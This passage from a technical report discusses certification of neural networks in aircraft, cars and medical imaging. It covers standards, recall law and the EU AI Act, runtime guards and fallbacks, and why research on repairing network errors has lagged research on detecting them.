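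The joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also late. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft due on 31 December, with supporting information and example uses to follow in June 2027. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The United States has similar difficulties. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

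A regulator can still give some credit for a formal proof. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) examined proofs of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and concluded that the tools had to be able to handle larger networks. Its test case was a network that estimates how long a part will last. Collins Aerospace (2023) summarised the outcome by calling formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for some of EASA's objectives, meaning that EASA expects to accept them as one way of meeting those objectives. EASA then used the results in a research project whose three example uses include ACAS Xu.

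A proof that small sensor errors cannot change an advisory could therefore earn only partial credit. It could support the robustness objective, but it would not show that the training data were suitable or that the advisories prevent collisions. A regulator would also want a reason to trust the verifier. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, the formal demonstration that it is fit for its job, if someone checks all its outputs independently. By the same principle, verifiers that produce machine-checkable proofs would be preferable.

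### Recalls and the EU AI Act

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and they do not need approval before they sell a car or change its software. If a carmaker finds a safety defect, it must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. An over-the-air update that corrects such a defect still counts as a recall.

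Companies can distribute over-the-air updates very quickly, but nobody outside the company has to confirm beforehand that a remedy works. Waymo's school-bus update reached its whole fleet in under two weeks, yet the violations continued. Europe requires more checking before release. Under UN Regulation No. 156, makers must have an approved system for managing software updates and must return to the authority if an update affects what the authority approved.

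Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and the first assessment covered. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

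These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under their own laws, which have to take the Act's requirements into account, so EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to the Act.

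### Guards

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a guard, a separate component that checks the network's output at runtime and overrides it when necessary. Because the network is unchanged, existing proofs about it remain valid. The guard can be ordinary code, which reviewers can trace to a requirement. However, the closed loop needs a new analysis because the vehicle no longer always follows the network's output.

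For the car approaching a wall, a guard could allow the network's velocity v only if p + Tv > 0, where p is the distance to the wall and T is the time until the next decision, and otherwise stop the car. This keeps the car safe with any network, as long as p is correct and the car responds at once. But the network may still be useless. If T is 0.5 seconds and the network computes v = −3p, every command would move the car one and a half times the remaining distance, so the guard rejects them all and the car never moves.

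Guards miss network errors caused by faults that also corrupt the guards' own inputs. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error in one encounter in 10,000, and a guard misses one such error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the cause of the error, the two fail together once in ten million encounters. If 1% of the network's dangerous errors come from a sensor fault that also prevents the guard from detecting them, the two fail together about 11 times as often. Separate sensors reduce this problem but add cost and weight, and fog can still affect two kinds of sensor at once.

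Guards also interrupt correct behaviour. A guard on a driving network has to allow for error in its measurements, and each false alarm may cause hard braking in traffic. In the Tempe crash, the delay Uber had added to avoid false alarms used up most of the time left for braking. It is harder to decide what a guard on an image classifier should check. It can flag images unlike the training data, but it will miss a familiar-looking X-ray that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

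### Simpler controllers and human backups

When a guard rejects an output, another controller has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler one that engineers can verify serves as the backup. The switch must happen while the backup can still keep the system safe. In Akinwande and colleagues' model, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, the car travels another 10 metres first, so the guard has to act at least 35 metres before the point where the car must stop.

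Switching to the simpler controller reduces performance, because it is usually slower, rougher or more cautious than the network. It may also have no safe action available. An aircraft cannot stop in flight the way a car often can on the road, and holding its course is the wrong response if the other aircraft is dead ahead. If the guard does not detect an error, the simpler controller does not take over.

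In a hospital, the fallback is usually a doctor. If a network reads 50,000 scans a year and refers 10% of them, radiologists have to read 5,000 and may still miss a disease that the network also missed. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role and training. When the Waymo car sent a remote assistant a question about a school bus, the assistant gave the wrong answer.

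### A table where the network is unproved

Collision avoidance has a better fallback, because the original table still exists. A verifier can divide the inputs into boxes and try to prove that the network gives an acceptable advisory everywhere in each box. The aircraft uses the network in the boxes where the proof succeeds and the table in the others. Engineers sometimes call this a safety net.

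The safety net needs additional memory. The thinned table takes up about 2.4 GB. If the proofs covered 96% of its states, the rest would need about 96 MB, which is within Julian and colleagues' estimate of what certified aircraft computers can hold. But the uncovered share could be much larger among the important states, those that call for a turn. In Boniol and colleagues' comparison, the networks disagreed with the tables in 30–43% of these states, and the safety net would have to contain every state where they disagreed.

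Errors in the table would remain, as would errors in the measurements that select a box. Advisories could also change abruptly when the system switched between the table and the network, so the combination needs its own proof that it prevents collisions. More fundamentally, an aircraft facing a single intruder would not need the network, because it could use Boniol and colleagues' compressed tables everywhere.

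### Limits on where the system may operate

The developer can also keep the system away from situations it handles badly. Werner and colleagues explain that developers of an aviation system must define an operational design domain for its machine-learning part, the conditions in which it is meant to work. After an error, the developers can narrow that domain without changing the weights. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood.

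Such limits are quick to impose and are often the best option while a repair goes through testing and approval. However, they can greatly restrict how much a system is used. A limit based on Bak and Tran's proof against collisions, which holds only at very high speeds, would ground nearly every unmanned aircraft. A hospital that used a network only with the X-ray machines in its validation data would have to go back to reading images manually whenever it bought a new machine.

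A limit also fails if the system cannot tell that it has reached the limit. A car can stay off a particular freeway by checking its position against a map, but to avoid construction zones it has to recognise the cones, which may be what its network gets wrong.

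## Why removing errors has had less attention than finding them

Refaeli and Katz wrote in 2021 that removing errors had received "lesser attention" than detecting them, but they gave no figures and were introducing a repair tool. They added that changing a network's weights directly had "recently gained some attention", and cited four works that did so. Sotoudeh and Thakur, who were also introducing a repair tool, drew the same contrast that year.

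Later papers repeat the claim. According to *Repairing DNN Architecture*, a 2023 comparison of repair tools, testing and robustness had attracted a lot of work, but relatively little effort had gone into helping developers whose model performs badly after its first training. It covers a different kind of repair, in which developers change a network's design or training settings rather than its trained weights. *DeepFix* (2026) states that testing methods can detect failures but give little indication of how to fix them. People who propose a repair tool have a reason to call the subject neglected, so these statements are weak evidence unless publication counts support them.

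### Counting repair methods

For their comparison of 16 methods, You and colleagues searched leading conferences and journals for words such as "repair", "debug" and "fix", then checked each paper by hand. They found 36 repair methods. The table sorts these by the year of the version that You and colleagues cite.

| Year | Repair methods |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 6 |
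| 2022 | 12 |
| 2023 | 6 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 2 |

Only 11 of the 36 methods date from 2021 or earlier, so Refaeli and Katz were writing near the start of a boom. Some of the listed dates are late, because 3M-DNN, REASSURE and SpecRepair all appeared as preprints in 2021. Counting them under that year gives nine methods each for 2021 and 2022. The fall after 2022 may not be real, because the list leaves out newer methods such as ISAR, ProRepair and RepTran. It effectively ends in 2024, since both entries for 2025 are variants of a method first published in 2023.

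The counts show that research on repair has grown. You and colleagues searched only for repair papers, however, so judging whether repair has caught up with testing and verification would require counting papers on those topics with the same kind of search.

Organised competition is a rougher comparison, since verification has a yearly contest and repair has no comparable one. The contest gives no credit for removing a violation. Developers of verifiers also share file formats for networks and properties and an evaluation platform that anyone can now run, as Ladner and colleagues describe. Repair does have some shared software, including AIREPAIR, a platform from 2023, and the framework that You and colleagues built for their own comparison. Before this software existed, developers mostly chose their own tests. Apricot's developers, for example, used only one collection of small photographs,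 and GenMuNN's used only handwritten digits.

Verification and repair have similar numbers of working programs, despite the difference in how the two fields are organised. Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 competition, and You and colleagues ran 16 repair methods. But the verification teams submitted programs that already worked with the common formats, whereas You and colleagues had to re-implement some of the repair methods. They started with 36 methods, then excluded one as too old and 19 because the code was not public or they could not reproduce or adapt the method. An outsider trying a published repair method therefore had less than an even chance of getting it to run in their own set-up.

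### Repair under other names

A search for "repair" misses most of the work that removes errors. You et al. excluded new training algorithms and network designs, which they regard as the machine-learning community's way of improving networks. They also excluded methods that target unfairness or backdoors, and tools that correct training code. Of the 36 methods that remained, 72% had appeared at conferences or in journals on software engineering or formal methods, the two fields where the term "repair" is mostly used.

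Machine-learning researchers pursue similar aims under other names. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a small set of new examples. Robust training, which includes certified training, makes a network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. Model editing changes a network's outputs for chosen inputs while trying to keep its other outputs unchanged, which is almost the definition of repair. Editable Training comes from model editing research, and You and colleagues count it among their 36 methods.

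Most methods for training neural networks reduce errors on average, but few guarantee that they will correct a particular known error or limit the damage elsewhere. In 2021 there were only about a dozen published methods for this kind of repair, while verification already had an annual contest, so repair had probably received less attention. That may still be true, but the number of repair methods has since more than tripled, and the evidence is now mostly the difference between repair and verification in shared tests and usable code. If removing errors also includes training that lowers error rates in general, it has probably not had less attention than finding them, because a large part of machine-learning research has that aim.

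### What practitioners say about repair tools

The most direct evidence on why companies avoid repair tools comes from You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*. They interviewed 22 developers from a range of industries, using prepared questions but leaving room for follow-ups. The interviews concerned the testing of networks that change over time. Three of the four researchers later worked on the comparison of 16 repair methods, and that paper reports two reasons why the methods had not caught on in industry:

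- Developers lacked confidence that the methods work, because researchers had tested them on different data and sometimes in improper ways.
- They feared that the methods pursue correct answers at the expense of robustness, fairness and the network's earlier correct behaviour.

The later paper doesn't report how many developers raised each concern. Its experiments address exactly these two concerns, so the summary may have left out others that mattered to the developers. Still, both worries are reasonable. The comparison found side effects in most methods, and Nakagawa and colleagues report that companies that need high reliability must minimize regressions when they update a network.

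The second reason, side effects, cannot alone explain why a developer would choose retraining over a repair tool, because ordinary retraining also breaks answers that used to be right, yet companies retrain all the time. The developers interviewed by You, Wang and colleagues described such regressions as one of the main difficulties in testing updated networks of any kind. Familiarity may explain more, because a team that has retrained a network many times has some idea of what usually goes wrong.

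Both reasons also concern users, so they do not explain why researchers would neglect repair. The number of repair methods suggests that researchers studied the subject seriously while industry ignored the results.

### Retraining as the usual remedy

Many developers may not look for a repair tool because they already have a remedy, which is to retrain the network on more data. One developer interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) had a network that was especially poor at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group. The developer found more data with many such names and retrained the network. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of machine-learning engineers as a continual loop of collecting and labelling data, experimenting, evaluating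 and monitoring. The loop has no separate step for repair, and engineers can repeat it when monitoring reveals a fall in performance.

Results from You and colleagues partly justify the habit. On the largest network in their comparison, methods based on retraining or fine-tuning fixed more errors than search-based methods without lowering accuracy. They were also practical to run. HUDD, one of the retraining methods, took about 12 hours on that network using a machine with two graphics cards.

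Sotoudeh and Thakur object that retraining and fine-tuning depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. If a run fails to correct an error, the developer cannot tell whether the correction is impossible or the settings were wrong, and may have to try many combinations. A linear program can determine whether changing a chosen layer can correct the error. They also note that privacy rules may require a company to delete the training data, and that fine-tuning on a few new examples can undo what a network learned from the old ones. These objections matter most where somebody has to demonstrate that a particular error is gone, whereas the developer with the misread names only had to see the results improve.

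Another reason to pass over weight repair is that the fault is often not in the weights. Zohra and Johnson's participants named poor or badly formatted input data as one of the most common causes of failure, and changing the weights to suit bad data would only hide the problem. The participants also doubted that one tool could do all the testing, debugging and repair. One argued that such a tool must make many assumptions and becomes less useful as soon as one assumption fails.

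This study is small. Its online survey drew 228 responses, of which 172 passed an attention check, but it has so far produced only four interviews. All four interviewees were academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience, and none can speak for a maker of aircraft or medical devices.

Larger studies of practitioners have tended to focus on finding errors. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) draws on 87 survey responses and seven interviews about testing. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn and Yang interviewed 18 practitioners about handling failures in image-recognition networks. They observe that researchers are proposing more and more methods for identifying and correcting errors, while little is known about how practitioners search for failures. By their account, research on detection is also disconnected from practice.

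In *How do developers actually fix a broken neural network?*, Islam, Pan and colleagues (2020) sorted more than 400 neural network fixes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into recurring patterns and considered how hard each would be to automate. Questions on that site probably come mostly from people still building a model, so we may learn little from these fixes about networks already in service.

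### Is a repair harder to judge than a counterexample?

The remaining explanations rest on well-established facts about repair. The claim that these facts led anyone to neglect repair is an inference, because none of the studies above collected researchers' reasons for choosing their subjects.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but repairing the network requires knowing what it should have done. A disagreement that DeepXplore finds between networks, for example, doesn't show which network is wrong, so a repair tool could not start from it.

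Removing an error requires knowing what the network should have output, but this is often easy to determine. A formal property already defines which outputs are acceptable. For local robustness, the network must give the changed image the same label as the original, and a labelled test image already includes the correct answer. For DeepXplore's images, a person can usually supply the label in a few seconds. Not knowing the correct output is a serious obstacle mainly in closed-loop failures, such as the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

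Judging the result is the harder part, because a repair may have broken the network's answers to other inputs. To show with 95% confidence that a repair breaks fewer than one in 1,000 answers, a developer needs about 3,000 representative inputs with no regressions, by the same 3/n rule that applies to road tests. Few of these inputs need labels, because an unchanged answer cannot be a regression. Testing is therefore manageable for a rate of one in 1,000 but impractical for the lower rates that aviation demands.

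This also makes a repair contest harder to score than a verification contest. A verifier's answer is either right or wrong, but the organisers of a repair contest would have to decide how to weigh regressions against corrected errors.

### Cost and size

Provable repair inherits the cost of verification and can add to it. A verifier looks for one input x that breaks a property. Repairing the network for a whole region X means finding a change δ to the weights such that

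for every x in X, N_θ+δ(x) lies in Y,

where Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Each candidate δ therefore poses a new verification problem. Even with a finite repair set, 3M-DNN needs many calls to a verifier, and in You and colleagues' comparison it ran out of memory on a network with 249 layers.

Computational difficulty alone cannot explain why repair has had less attention than verification, because verification is NP-complete too, and its difficulty attracted researchers. Some provable repair methods also avoid this difficulty. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing even one layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard, but their method needs only a linear program. In tests by You and colleagues, provable methods were among the fastest on small networks. 3M-DNN took between 17 and 49 seconds on the four networks it could handle, although the tests let it change only one part of each.

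The limit on size is a better-supported explanation for low use. You et al. found that the repair methods they tested worked better on small networks. *Repairing DNN Architecture* reported a similar result for tools that change a model's design or training settings. Every tool failed to find a fix on larger models, and random changes sometimes did as well as the tools or better. Many repair methods also depend on a particular kind of network. For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of whole regions works only if the network is piecewise linear, which excludes the smooth functions common in transformers.

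A company with a large network therefore has little reason to adopt most of these methods. But this doesn't explain why repair has been studied less, since research on verification grew even though verifiers could handle only tiny networks in 2017. All the methods that You and colleagues tested used image classification as their standard task, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform on networks that steer vehicles or process text.

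### Approval

Any change to a network's weights can reopen its approval process, so a manufacturer might prefer a guard or an operating limit to a repair. This explanation has the least evidence of all. It is a reasonable inference from the rules for aircraft and medical devices, but approval is not one of the two industry concerns that You and colleagues report.

The rules apply to retraining as much as to repair, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other. They might even favour repair, because a manufacturer that has to justify every change would benefit from a method that alters one layer and proves the effect. The explanation also fails for cars in the United States, where manufacturers don't need approval before changing the software.

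### Whether the imbalance is reasonable

Errors must be found before anyone can remove them, so some delay in repair research was inevitable. Several provable repair methods, including 3M-DNN and SpecRepair, also rely on a verifier. Better verifiers therefore make better repair tools possible, with little benefit in the other direction.

Finding an error is useful even if nobody repairs the weights, because the developer can withhold the network, add a guard or keep the system out of the situations where it fails. Repairing a network too early may also waste effort, as with the 28 ACAS Xu repairs that enforced a mistaken property. More work on the specification would have been more useful.

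These arguments justify a delay in work on repair, but they are less convincing as a defence of the present balance between finding errors and removing them. On the ACAS Xu networks, the leading verifiers can now settle every standard query in under two minutes. The violation of property 8 has been public since 2017, yet none of the three attempts to repair it by changing weights ended with a proof for the whole input set. Faster detection would have helped these attempts only by shortening the checks between rounds of repair.

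Finding more violations has also become easy. In the 2026 competition, a minimal tool with no case splitting found most of the counterexamples found by the winner. A repair track could start from these confirmed violations. The organisers could use the leading verifiers to check whether each repaired network satisfies its property, and compare the old and new networks on other inputs to count the changes. A single score would require them to decide how heavily to penalise regressions, but they could instead publish the two figures separately and let users weigh them.

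Given the 36 existing methods, repair seems to be held back less by a shortage of ideas than by a lack of common tests, code that outsiders can run, and an explanation of why a correction in one place causes errors in another. You et al. found that combining the old and new networks reduces these side effects, but they describe this as treating symptoms and call for research into how the side effects arise. Developers already distrust results from methods tested only on images the inventors chose, so another such method would do little to persuade them.
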